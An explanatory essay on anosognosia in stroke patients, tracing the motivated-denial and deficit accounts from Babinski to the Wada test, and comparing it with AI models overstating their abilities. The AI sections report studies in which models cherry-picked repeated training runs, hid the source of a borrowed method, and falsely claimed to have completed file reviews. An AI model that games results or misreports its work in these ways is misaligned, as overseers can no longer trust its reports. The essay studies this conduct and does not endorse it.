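# Motivated denial or cognitive deficit: why patients are unaware of their impairments, and why AI systems overstate what they can do

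## What does it mean to be unaware of one's own failings, and which two explanations compete?

Anosognosia is a person's unawareness of, or failure to acknowledge, an impairment caused by brain damage. Neurologists know it best from stroke patients with hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body caused by damage to the opposite side of the brain. Some of these patients insist that nothing is wrong with the paralysed arm or leg. Clinicians have disagreed about the reason for more than a century. Some hold that patients deny the paralysis to protect themselves from unbearable news, others that the stroke has left them unable to detect it, and many now combine the two views. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, present a similar problem. They often overstate their knowledge or success, and researchers cannot tell from these claims alone whether the models lack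 information about their own reliability or have been trained to sound sure regardless.

Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, give a typical bedside conversation with a patient whose left arm and leg are completely paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Asked why they are in hospital, the patient mentions only having felt unwell. When the doctor asks whether they can move their left arm, they say they can. The doctor then asks the patient to touch the doctor's hand with it, waits, and asks whether they have done so. "Yes, I have," the patient replies. Not every patient with anosognosia reports movements that never happened; some simply deny that the limb is weak.

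The AI case comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way to train language models. Their methods were compared with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. At comparable running times, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none. The models' write-ups made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, which can make a useless method look good by chance if there are enough attempts. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some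 of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherence.

### Babinski's patients

The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", at a meeting of the Neurological Society of Paris in June 1914. In *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, Babinski (1914) described two women who denied that their left sides were paralysed. He singled out the phenomenon and named it, but he was not the first to observe it. Several eminent colleagues in the audience recalled similar patients of their own, and German-speaking physicians had published cases of unrecognised blindness and paralysis since the 1880s (Viader, *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*).

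His definition already leaves room for doubt, since he said that these patients do not know, or *seem* not to know, that they are paralysed. Viader finds the same doubt in a French report of 1893, in which Dejerine and Vialet wrote that a blind man did not want to admit he was blind. Their wording leaves open whether the man was unable or unwilling to recognise his condition.

Babinski also described patients who knew of their paralysis but attached no importance to it, an indifference he proposed to call anosodiaphoria. For example, a patient in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* volunteered nothing about her arm and conceded only after insistent questioning that it did not move well, adding that she was not left-handed anyway. Cubelli (2017), in *Anosodiaphoria in a Simenon's character*, cites four patients with anosodiaphoria who had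 no anosognosia, which supports Babinski's distinction between the two. Other authors treat indifference as the mild end of a scale that runs up to flat denial, and this choice affects how many patients count as unaware.

### How common it is

Estimates of how common anosognosia is vary widely. Pia and Berti report it in 20 to 50% of patients with hemiplegia after damage to the right hemisphere. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, cite figures from 13% to 58% for right-hemisphere damage. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, gives 10 to 18% for patients with weakness on one side just after a stroke.

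Much of the spread in reported rates comes from clinicians using different cutoffs for anosognosia. A common scale runs from 0, for patients who mention the weakness unprompted, to 3, for patients who do not acknowledge it even after the examiner has demonstrated it. Patients who admit the problem only when asked about the arm score 1, and some studies count them as anosognosic. Simioni and colleagues report that excluding these patients lowers the range for right-sided damage to between 10 and 32%. Rates also depend on when patients are examined, because unawareness is much more common soon after the stroke than in the chronic phase.

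The method of questioning can change the figure just as much. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, so many of these patients cannot take part in an interview. In one study that Simioni and colleagues review, researchers had to exclude 22 of 42 patients with left-sided damage from a spoken interview, which found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. A test that used drawings of everyday actions and a visual answer scale excluded only 12 patients and found anosognosia in as many as 40%. Across the 25 studies in the review, the rate after left-sided damage ranged from 3.6% to 50%.

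It is also unclear exactly what a patient is unaware of. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026) distinguishes patients who cannot grasp that they have a disability at all from those who recognise it once a task goes wrong. The diagnosis may therefore depend on whether the examiner asks before or after the failed attempt. A patient may also admit to being paralysed and still expect to manage as before, so *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) treats awareness of a paralysis separately from awareness of its consequences.

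### Lying, motive and inability

A patient with a paralyzed arm may say "I can move my arm" for different reasons, and the statement alone does not show which one applies. The patient may know about the paralysis and be lying, perhaps to go home sooner. Or the patient may be sincere, but only because the truth would be too painful. In that case, signs of the paralysis reach the brain, but a motive prevents the patient from believing them. It is also possible that no motive is involved. The patient would accept the paralysis if they could detect it, but the stroke has damaged the signals that would reveal it, or the brain's ability to compare intended and actual movement.

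Babinski asked whether the unawareness was feigned or real. Langer and Bogousslavsky write that he ultimately concluded that his patients were not pretending, whereas Viader finds no firm verdict in the 1914 communication. They may both be right, since Babinski returned to the subject in 1918 and 1923 and could have reached his conclusion then. Later observation makes pretence an unlikely general explanation. Clinicians expected patients to concede once they saw the limb fail to move, but Langer and Bogousslavsky report that many held to their belief and made more elaborate excuses when challenged. Someone lying for advantage would have little to gain from a claim the doctor had just disproved in front of them.

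Two accounts compete to explain why patients who are not pretending are unaware of their impairments. The defence account, also known as motivated denial, holds that the patient is unaware because awareness would be too painful. The deficit account holds that brain damage has impaired the processes that would reveal the loss. Both accounts can draw on Babinski's work. He excluded patients with dementia, so a general decline of intellect could not explain his cases. But Gainotti notes that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded paralysis for years and then appeared not to notice it when they had it, which made a protective motive seem plausible. Some families regarded the unawareness as a mercy and asked the doctors not to disturb it. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed the defence account into a full theory in the 1950s. A mixed account holds that brain damage and emotion or motivation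 both help cause the unawareness.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart. The defence account implies that the patient registers the paralysis at some level, because a defence needs something to defend against. Clinicians do observe implicit awareness, in which a patient's behaviour or reaction times suggest that he or she registers an impairment while denying it in words. One man in the vestibular stimulation study complained of nothing, yet could not understand why nobody helped him to get up and walk. He may have registered that he needed help, or he may only have thought the staff inattentive. But even a clear case of implicit awareness would not settle the dispute, because brain damage could also cut off information that guides behaviour from the processes that produce speech and explicit belief.

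A better test is to make the truth less painful or more rewarding. This should weaken the unawareness if a motive sustains it, but a patient who has lost the means of detecting the paralysis should go on denying it. The test is not perfect, since a reward might also make a patient attend more closely and so compensate for a partial deficit, but the two accounts at least predict different results.

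### How a language model comes to report on itself

Asking the same question about AI systems requires some background on how developers make them. A language model is a very large set of numbers used to calculate the probabilities of what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and gradually adjust the numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the words that actually follow. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

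Developers then train the model further on its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Collecting a human judgement for every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model scores each new answer, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some tasks do not require human preferences because a program can check a sum against the known result or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Developers then reward the answers that pass. None of these procedures by itself makes the reward depend on whether the model describes its own reliability correctly, but developers can add that requirement. They can also reward abstention (declining to answer or saying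 "I don't know").

The usual standard for judging a model's confidence is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated if 70 answers are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 50 are. Calibration is different from knowledge. If the model had given 50% confidence each time and got 50 right, it would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing any more. A well-calibrated model also can't necessarily pick out its mistakes, since 70% confidence in every answer does not show which 30 are wrong.

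The confidence in this example is *stated* confidence, the certainty that a model expresses in words or as a number. Researchers can also look for *internal* confidence, which is information in the model's output probabilities or internal activity about how likely an answer is to be correct. The two can differ. For example, a model might write that it is certain of an answer to which it assigned a probability of one half.

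### The same question for AI

Overclaiming means stating more knowledge, ability or success than one has, whatever the cause. As with anosognosia, an observer can establish it without knowing its cause. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) deliberately measured it without inferring intent. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once, and compared each final report with the record of what the model had opened. The criterion was lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Even so, the model left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the model claimed to have finished, in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the rest, about a fifth, it admitted that the review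 was partial. Here too, the headline rate depends on whether one counts silence along with false statements.

There are two competing explanations for why an AI model overstates what it can do. The first is a self-knowledge defect, meaning that the model reports confidently without any usable information about its own reliability. The second is a trained disposition, meaning that the model reports confidently whatever information it has, because training rewarded confident reports. The self-knowledge defect corresponds to the deficit account of patients' unawareness. The trained disposition takes the place of the motive in the defence account, although it requires only a history of reward, not a pain to avoid.

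A defect in self-knowledge does not easily explain either study's findings. In the file reviews, the text in front of the model when it wrote its report included a record of which files it had opened. This does not prove that the model used the record, just as a paralysed arm in plain view does not prove that the patient has taken in the paralysis. The Epoch AI transcripts are stronger evidence, because both models had recognised that repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye also describe a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which based its method on the human researchers' work, searched the code for the researchers' method by name, and did not mention it when presenting its own. In these cases the relevant information was available and had already shaped what the model did. The omission could still resemble either a lie or a habit of writing successful-looking reports without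 consulting what the model has just worked out.

Calling a model "unaware" here means only that information about its own performance does not govern what it reports. It does not imply that the model is conscious. The word applies under both explanations, and both may be true of the same model. For example, training could reward confident answers in subjects where the model cannot tell good answers from bad. Researchers can begin to separate the two explanations by checking whether the model's internal confidence tracks accuracy where its stated confidence does not, and by changing the reward for honestly admitting its limits to see whether it does so more often.

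## Why did clinicians come to explain denied paralysis as a psychological defence?

The defence account starts from Babinski's remark that one woman had dreaded paralysis before she developed it. Phelps (2014) quotes the French sentence in *Blind to Their Blindness*, a history of the diagnosis, and adds that Edwin Weinstein pointed to it in 1963. The woman's fear makes her silence about the paralysis more puzzling, since someone who has worried about paralysis for years ought to notice it quickly. But she was a single patient, many people dread a stroke, and she would have been just as silent if she had lost the ability to detect her paralysis.

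### Schilder's "organic repression"

Paul Schilder, a Viennese psychiatrist and psychoanalyst, turned the suspicion into a theory. In a 1923 book on people's awareness of their own bodies, he attacked Babinski's sharp division between organic symptoms, which come from brain damage, and hysterical ones, which have a psychological origin. Schilder argued that a patient's apparent unawareness always hides a wish not to know. In his view, the patient turns her thoughts away from the affected side of her body along with her eyes and head.

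Schilder held what would now be called a mixed account. He thought that the wish was not enough by itself and that a mechanism in the brain worked together with a mechanism of repression, a combination he called "organic repression". Psychoanalysts use "repression" for keeping painful thoughts out of consciousness, but Schilder used it more loosely. Phelps explains that, for Schilder, an experience could sink into the background of bodily awareness without disappearing from it. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe the result as closer to an instinctive urge to overlook the paralysed side than to a psychological act.

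Schilder's first full case was a young woman, Hermine H., who had hit her head in a bicycle accident. He and a colleague, Heinz Hartmann, examined her in 1924. She denied having fallen, said that she was lying on someone's camp bed, and explained the white wrapping round her head by saying that she had washed her hair. When Schilder held up a mirror, she called the wrapping a towel, then remarked that there was a small hand towel under the bandage. Schilder and Hartmann took the word "bandage" as evidence that she knew enough about the wound to keep the knowledge from herself. The word is weak evidence for that. By Phelps's account, Schilder had just asked her whether the wrapping was a bandage, so she may only have been repeating him, and she was still recovering from a serious blow to the head.

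Kurt Goldstein, who treated brain-injured soldiers in Frankfurt, reached a similar view in a different way. His best-known patient, Johann Schneider, had shrapnel wounds at the back of the head and could no longer recognise words by sight. He could still read slowly by tracing the letters with tiny movements of his head or fingers. When Goldstein stopped him from moving, he could not read at all. Schneider did not know he was doing this, and even after Goldstein pointed it out, he insisted that everybody read this way.

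Goldstein reasoned that this ignorance helped Schneider to recover by sparing him the distress of a constant struggle. He had seen other soldiers who were keenly aware of their disabilities, and some who had only occasional trouble speaking gave up speech altogether. These cases suggest that unawareness can be useful, but they do not show that Schneider was unaware for that reason, since people often fail to notice how they perform a practised skill.

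### Weinstein and Kahn's theory

Schilder moved to the United States in 1928 and Goldstein in 1934, and Weinstein encountered their ideas as a young doctor in New York. During the Second World War he served as an army psychiatrist in Tunisia and Italy, where he saw soldiers with what doctors called Old Sergeant's syndrome. These soldiers denied that anything was wrong with them, even when they could no longer walk. Some eventually admitted it, but they often denied it again when Weinstein gave them sodium amytal, a sedative. He suspected that the drug had changed the general state of the brain and released a latent tendency to deny. But sedation also clouds memory and judgement, so these relapses do not prove that the denial was motivated.

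After the war Weinstein worked at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with the psychologist Robert Kahn. One of their patients, F.M., was a 38-year-old woman with a tumour in the right temporal lobe. Before coming to the hospital she had been terrified of an operation: "It will make me soft brained, and I'll end up in an asylum." After the operation her left arm was completely paralysed and her left leg very weak, but she said that nothing was wrong with either. When Weinstein held her left arm in front of her face, she told him that it was his. She also denied having had an operation, even when she saw her shaven head in a mirror. About ten days after surgery she admitted that the arm was weak and said that she had "a cancer", but she still denied the operation.

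Weinstein and Kahn (1955) set out the theory most fully in *Denial of illness*, the first book devoted entirely to anosognosia. According to Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022), in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn believed that all people are motivated to deny illness and disability, and that an unconscious defence softens the distress of a catastrophe such as hemiplegia.

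Weinstein and Kahn added personality to their explanation because a motive that everyone has cannot explain why only some patients deny their paralysis. They argued that denial occurs in people who treat health and work as moral matters. Such people feel guilty about being ill, put off seeing a doctor, and believe that others will think less of them if they admit weakness. Illness threatens their standing and sense of identity as well as their comfort, so they have a stronger motive to deny it.

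Many perfectionists fall ill without claiming that a paralysed arm works, so Weinstein and Kahn's explanation also required brain damage. They said that the tumours created the conditions for denial, rather than causing it, by changing the "milieu of brain function" so that patients dealt with other people differently. A tendency once expressed in a stoical remark or a missed appointment could then become a flat statement that the arm was fine. Gainotti quotes their definition of denial as a form of social behaviour by which the patient "adapts to the stress of his disability".

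This put them at odds with a group of neurologists in Los Angeles, who held that the sole cause of anosognosia was damage to particular places in the right half of the brain. Weinstein and Kahn replied that their patients never denied just one thing. Besides paralysis or blindness, they denied operations, incontinence, burns, impotence and being in hospital. Damage to a system that keeps track of the left arm would not explain why F.M. denied her operation. The breadth of the denials counts against a narrow lesion theory, at least for these patients, but it does not favour a psychological defence over general confusion, which can also leave a patient wrong about many things at once. Weinstein and Kahn knew that other doctors would diagnose confusion in such patients, and thought that diagnosis mistaken.

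### Explicit and implicit denial

Weinstein and Kahn called it explicit denial when a patient said that nothing was wrong. They also recognised implicit denial, in which patients never said this but behaved in ways that seemed to distance them from the illness. Implicit denial is different from implicit awareness. Patients who were withdrawn and depressed, or who would not cooperate in physiotherapy, were suspected of implicit denial.

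They widened the syndrome further to include patients who got the hospital's name wrong or said it was closer to home than it was. One patient might call Mount Sinai a restaurant, and F.M. called it "Mount Cyanide". They also counted dark jokes as part of the syndrome, along with clichés such as "Once you admit you're sick, you are licked."

Weinstein and Kahn thought that a patient who called a paralysed arm a "dummy" or an old piece of equipment that no longer worked was describing the paralysis accurately but in symbols, because the plain facts hurt too much to state. They applied this even to patients who seemed entirely unaware, and wrote that the show of unawareness itself indicated "a very definite awareness of the traumatic implications".

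Some of these readings are persuasive. A patient who calls the arm "an old piece of equipment that doesn't work" seems to have registered something about it. But Weinstein and Kahn's theory was almost impossible to disprove. If admitting the paralysis in a metaphor and denying it outright both show that a patient knows about it, then nothing he says about the arm could be evidence that he doesn't. Adding withdrawal and depression as signs of denial made this worse, since a patient may refuse physiotherapy because he understands his condition all too well.

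### The tumour patients and their relatives

The first evidence came from patients with brain tumours. In 1949 Weinstein, Kahn and their mentor Sidney Tarachow presented 24 such patients to the American Neurological Association, with Goldstein as the only discussant. Doctors had confirmed a tumour in every patient, so none had a purely psychiatric illness. The 1950 paper that introduced F.M. described 22 patients. But studying only patients who deny being ill cannot show how they differ from patients with similar damage who admit it.

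Weinstein and Kahn looked to patients' pasts to explain why some denied their illness and others did not. They devised questionnaires and interviews that asked relatives, friends and colleagues what the patient had been like before the illness, and in 1953 they published a paper on personality. The informants described the patients who denied illness as compulsive, rigid, over-conscientious and domineering worriers. Formica and colleagues report that, before they fell ill, patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope more often than patients who were aware of their deficits.

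Relying on informants was sensible, because a patient who denies being paralysed is a poor judge of his own character, while a wife or colleague may have watched him deal with illness for years. If relatives of both groups had given the same descriptions, that would have been strong evidence against the theory, so the reported difference is some evidence for it.

But the relatives were recalling the past when they already knew how the patient was behaving now. A husband who has just heard his wife deny an operation will easily recall times she made light of a fever, while the husband of a patient who admits her paralysis has no reason to search his memory for them. An interviewer who knows which patients are in denial can also press harder for the expected answer. Both effects would produce a difference between the groups even if none existed before the illness.

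Tumours raise a further difficulty because they grow slowly and can change a person before anyone suspects a tumour. F.M.'s husband could tell her old character from the new. He told the doctors that she had always been compulsive and inclined to worry, but that in recent weeks she had become forgetful and so relaxed that she watched their young child play with razor blades. When the change is slower, a relative might mistake an early symptom for a lifelong trait.

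Phelps also criticises Weinstein and Kahn for publishing few details about individual patients, despite their interest in personality, and for sorting people into types using forms and ticked boxes. F.M.'s fear of surgery is one of the few personal details in her history, and it appears as an afterthought. Under the theory, each patient's denial has a private meaning, which readers can check only against a fairly full account of that patient's life. Even perfectly accurate informants could establish only that a certain kind of person is more likely to deny a paralysis. Personality might affect how patients talk to doctors about a loss they can barely detect, without being the reason they are unaware of it. Later questionnaire studies of personality provided a better test of its claimed link to denial.

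### Denial in people with intact brains

The best outside support for Weinstein and Kahn's starting point comes from illnesses that do not damage the brain. *Myocardial infarction and denial* (1989), a case report on a patient who put off seeking care for a heart attack, treats denial as something everyone uses to some extent to cope with fear. Such delays can be deadly, and Covino and colleagues (2011) note that heart patients benefit most from treatment in the first hour after symptoms begin, yet many receive it much later. They also say that people who have survived earlier attacks may come to think they are immune. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite a study of patients with stroke, heart disease and lung cancer which concluded that denial protected the seriously ill from frustration and despair. They add that denial in heart patients seemed to help during the acute phase but do harm later.

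Denial of heart disease supports the claim that people without brain damage can be motivated to deny illness, even at the risk of their lives. It does not establish that the same motive makes a stroke patient claim to move a paralysed arm. Chest pain is ambiguous, so a frightened man can interpret it in his own favour and tell himself that it is indigestion. A stroke patient who says that he has just touched the doctor's hand is contradicting something that both of them can see. Weinstein and Kahn included brain damage in their explanation because ordinary denial does not go this far.

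Covino and colleagues also report that heart patients who are better at identifying their emotions or bodily sensations seek treatment earlier. Some of the delay that doctors attribute to denial may therefore come from difficulty reading the body's signals, which is closer to a deficit than a motive. People can also fail to notice a loss even if they have no brain damage and no wish to deny it. *Practical psychiatry in medicine part 3* (1977) gives the example of a man who is slowly going deaf and gets annoyed with everyone else for mumbling.

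Evidence from stroke patients is more telling. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that denial in patients' behaviour soon after a stroke was independent of anosognosia. They also found that it was associated with less fear at the time and more depression later. If that is right, the protective denial seen in heart and cancer patients also occurs after a stroke, but it is different from being unaware of a paralysis. How much the two overlap will depend on how researchers measure each of them, particularly if they use Weinstein and Kahn's very broad idea of denial.

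### Three decades of influence

Langer and Bogousslavsky write that the emotional theory of denial dominated the field for more than three decades from the 1950s. Phelps, however, reports that other researchers cited Weinstein and Kahn hundreds of times but criticised them more often than they praised them. The accounts may differ partly because they consider different groups of researchers. The theory was popular in neuropsychiatry, which combined the study of the brain with the study of the mind, but that field was declining as neurology and psychiatry separated during the 1950s.

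Several things favoured the psychological explanation at the outset. The Harvard psychologist Karl Lashley had persuaded many researchers, including Weinstein, that the higher functions of the mind have no fixed place in the brain. Anyone who agreed had little reason to look for a specific site of damage that caused anosognosia. Psychoanalysis was also influential in American psychiatry, and Rangell (1954), in *Archives of Neurology and Psychiatry. LXIX, 1953*, summarised the personality study for readers of the *Psychoanalytic Quarterly*. Weinstein credited the work of the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan and the anthropologist Edward Sapir on relationships and symbolic language with shaping his early ideas about denial.

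The theory also offered answers to questions that a map of brain damage did not answer, such as why one patient denied being paralysed when another did not, and why patients made the particular excuses they did. As late as 1977, *Practical psychiatry in medicine part 3* suggested to doctors that brain-damaged patients who fail to report their symptoms may perceive them, become anxious and unconsciously deny them.

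By then the neurologist Norman Geschwind had revived the search for causes in the brain's wiring. In 1961 he and the psychologist Edith Kaplan examined a police officer after surgeons had removed a tumour from the left side of his brain. With his eyes closed and a hammer in his left hand, the man made the correct hammering movement but said he would use the object to comb his hair. He turned a key as if unlocking a door but said it was for erasing a blackboard. Geschwind and Kaplan concluded that information from the left hand reached the right half of the brain but could not cross to the speech areas in the left half. The post-mortem only partly supported this, since the fibres connecting the two halves were markedly thinned in one region but had no visible lesion.

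The officer had no reason to protect himself from knowing that he was holding a hammer, so his answers showed that a brain-damaged patient can give a fluent, false account of his own actions without a defensive motive. Weinstein and Kahn could still argue that F.M.'s remarks meant something to her, but they could no longer treat the strangeness of an excuse as a sign of a hidden motive. In 1965 Geschwind extended the idea of disconnection to a wide range of disorders, and from the mid-1970s American neurologists again looked mainly to the site of the damage for an explanation.

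Weinstein changed his theory too. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, he came to think that disrupted connections in the brain lead to anosognosia and weaken the patient's sense of what matters emotionally, while the patient develops metaphors for an inner reality. He and Robert Friedland also accepted that motive alone could not explain why anosognosia follows damage to the right half of the brain more often than damage to the left. In his earlier account, the tumours had only set the conditions for denial, but disrupted connections now helped to explain why a patient was unaware. Weinstein (1996), in *Symbolic aspects of confabulation following brain injury*, discussed the brain dysfunction behind patients' false stories, but still argued that the stories were symbolic, helped patients to adapt, and were shaped by the person who told them.

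## Which neurological findings count against defence as the whole explanation?

Neurologists raised several objections to the defence account, including the problem that the right half of the brain posed for Weinstein. Pia and Berti list four, and Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) add others in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*. These objections apply most directly to a pure defence account, which holds that the wish not to know is enough by itself to make a patient unaware. Neither Schilder nor Weinstein went that far, since both also required brain damage. But the pure account makes definite predictions, and where they fail, something other than a motive has to explain the result.

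Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms (2014), in *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, count eight historical arguments against defence and reject all of them. But they claim only that psychological defence is one of several processes involved, at least in some patients.

### Left and right paralysis

Patients deny left-sided paralysis, which follows damage to the right hemisphere, more often than right-sided paralysis. If they denied paralysis only because it is frightening, the rates should be about equal, or perhaps higher for the right side, where most people have their better hand. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012) cites a pooled analysis of 280 patients in which 54.1% of those with right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their paralysis, against 9.2% of those with left-hemisphere damage. A Copenhagen study of 566 consecutive stroke patients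 found 36% and 9%. Another population study found a smaller gap, 20.6% against 13%.

Critics reply that aphasia, or loss of language, hides many cases of unawareness after left-sided damage. Their main evidence is that Cocchini and colleagues, using the picture test in 2009, found a rate of 40% instead of 10%. Simioni and colleagues conclude that unawareness after left-sided damage is less rare than neurologists had assumed.

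The 40% is hard to compare with the usual figures for right-sided damage, which come from interviews about whether the limb is weak. In the picture test, patients rate how well they could carry out everyday actions that need both hands. Patients with right-sided damage also look less aware when they rate themselves this way. When Vocat and colleagues had such patients rate themselves on tasks like opening a bottle a week after the stroke, 52% overrated themselves, although only 18% clearly lacked awareness of the weakness in an interview. On the other hand, Cocchini's patients were on average 74 days past their strokes, by which time unawareness has usually faded, so 40% is surprisingly high. A fair comparison would give both groups the same test at the same time after the stroke.

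Untested patients probably can't account for the whole gap. In the studies that Simioni and colleagues reviewed, 145 of 640 patients with left-sided damage went untested, mostly because of language problems. Between 12 and 15% of the other 495 were unaware. Even if half of the untested patients had been unaware, the overall rate would be only 21 to 23%. This estimate is rough because some studies did not report how many patients they had left out.

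Some neurologists argue that the left-hemisphere cases are exceptions, found in people whose hemispheres have reversed roles. Baier and colleagues found one severely unaware patient among 66 with left-sided damage. She had no aphasia despite a large lesion, and a scan showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. If most left-sided cases were like hers, unawareness would be linked even more closely to damage in the hemisphere not used for language than the raw figures suggest. But another study found that 95% of patients with left-sided damage were right-handed, whether or not they were unaware. This gives no sign of unusual brain organisation in the unaware group, though handedness is only a rough guide to it.

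Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms accept the asymmetry but explain it differently. They argue that damage to an emotion-regulation system in the right hemisphere plays a key role in anosognosia. This would explain why a patient with right-sided damage denies the paralysis when an equally frightened patient with left-sided damage does not. On this view, defence is no longer the whole explanation, because the difference between the two patients comes from the location of the damage.

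### The Wada test

Before operating on a patient with epilepsy, surgeons need to know which half of the brain the patient relies on for language and memory. In the Wada test, doctors inject a barbiturate sedative into the artery that supplies one hemisphere. For a few minutes that hemisphere largely stops working and the opposite side of the body becomes weak or paralysed, while the doctors test language and memory. They can also ask the patient about the paralysis, either while it lasts or afterwards.

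The Wada test, which anaesthetises one hemisphere at a time and briefly paralyses the opposite side of the body, is close to an experiment on denial. Doctors often test both hemispheres of the same patient, so personality cannot explain a difference between the two sides. Patients also expect the paralysis, and it is brief, so they have little to defend against. If denial were purely a defence, we would expect little of it, and no more on one side than on the other.

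Gilmore and colleagues tested eight patients in 1992. All eight recalled having been paralysed after left-hemisphere injections, but none did after right-hemisphere injections. Larger series by Adair, Lu, Durkin and Dywan, each with colleagues, gave less clear-cut results. The table combines figures from Simioni and colleagues and from Azouvi and Peskine.

| Series | Unaware after right-hemisphere injection | Unaware after left-hemisphere injection |
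|---|---|---|
| Gilmore | 100% | 0% |
| Adair | 97% | 48% |
| Lu | 80% | 59% |
| Durkin | 94% | 86% |
| Dywan | 66% | 66% |

Aphasia also complicates these comparisons, because an injection into the left hemisphere usually disrupts speech. Breier, Adair and colleagues studied videotapes of 54 patients with this problem in mind in *Dissociation of anosognosia for hemiplegia and aphasia during left-hemisphere anesthesia* (1995). They concluded that aphasia may distort the count of unaware patients after left-hemisphere injections, but that unawareness of paralysis was still more common after injections into the right hemisphere.

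Patients who are questioned afterwards may also have noticed the paralysis and then forgotten it. Adair's group asked patients both during the test and three minutes after the injection, and found similar rates of unawareness. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation* (2000) also reports that unawareness was common while the hemisphere was still inactive, so forgetting does not explain all of the unawareness.

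In *Anosognosia during the intracarotid amobarbital (Wada) test is unrelated to memory score*, Van Ness, Agostini and colleagues (2002) found no significant difference between left- and right-hemisphere injections. They asked about the paralysis after 140 injections, and patients remembered it after only seven, five of which were left-hemisphere injections. With so few memories, the study could hardly have detected a difference. Van Ness and colleagues suggest that the drug may matter, since Gilmore had used a different barbiturate.

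The asymmetry in the Wada test is therefore less certain than the first eight patients suggested. But the overall rates are a bigger problem for the defence account than the difference between the sides. In every series in the table, most patients were unaware of their paralysis after a right-hemisphere injection. They had come for epilepsy surgery and were not selected for being rigid or over-conscientious. If two-thirds or more of them can become unaware within minutes, unawareness cannot require an unusual personality.

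Weinstein could have replied that everyone wants to deny illness and that the drug releases the wish. He had said much the same about soldiers whose denial returned under sodium amytal, the barbiturate Van Ness and colleagues used. The reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it has to explain why so many people would need protection from a harmless weakness they were expecting.

### Denying one impairment and admitting another

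A stroke often causes several losses at once, and patients may recognise some but not others. One of Babinski's patients complained of an old phlebitis, an inflamed vein, while apparently unaware that half her body was paralysed. Azouvi and Peskine describe other patients who admit that a leg is weak but do not recognise weakness in the arm on the same side. Defence alone does not easily explain this pattern, because someone avoiding bad news might be expected to avoid the worst of it, or all of it.

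Defence can explain Babinski's patient, because an old vein problem is safe to complain about and talking about it may keep attention away from the paralysis. It is harder to explain patients who acknowledge their paralysis but not another loss. Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues found a few patients who were severely unaware of losing part of their field of vision but fully or mostly aware of their paralysis. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found that patients could be unaware of paralysis, loss of feeling or loss of vision in any combination. No single ranking of losses from bearable to unbearable fits all these patients. If each patient can have a different ranking, the account no longer predicts which loss anyone will deny.

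Vocat and colleagues looked for the same selectivity in patients with right-hemisphere strokes. None of the patients overrated what they could do with the right hand alone. The researchers also asked them to list as many animals, or words beginning with M, as they could in a minute, and to estimate how many they had produced. Errors in these estimates were almost unrelated to unawareness of the paralysis. Whatever caused the unawareness did not make the patients unrealistic about their abilities in general.

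Another of their comparisons is weaker. Many stroke patients have neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space, and may be unaware of that as well. Vocat and colleagues report that unawareness of neglect was unrelated to unawareness of paralysis, but the correlations were 0.34 at one week and 0.57 at six months, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations this large can miss statistical significance in small groups, as these did, so the two kinds of unawareness may well be linked.

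By contrast, Weinstein and Kahn reported that their patients never denied just one thing. The findings probably differ because the patients did. According to Vocat and colleagues, Weinstein and Kahn wrote in 1950 that their patients with anosognosia were always disoriented, which would make errors on many subjects likely. Vocat's group excluded anyone with major confusion. Selective unawareness in clear-headed patients is equally strong evidence against general confusion and against a general wish to be well as explanations.

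### The first days after a stroke

Vocat and colleagues found unawareness in 32% of patients at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months (one of the 19 patients they could still examine). In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019), all 29 patients were unaware at first, and 15 of the 22 who were examined again acknowledged the paralysis within a week.

Pia and Berti argue that the defence account doesn't fit denial that appears early and then fades. A psychological defence takes time to develop, they say, so denial should be rare at first and become more common later. This is the weakest of the objections, because a defence account can explain the time course quite easily. People can refuse to believe terrible news the moment they hear it, and denial in heart patients seems to help most in the acute phase. Denial should also fade if patients slowly get used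 to their condition.

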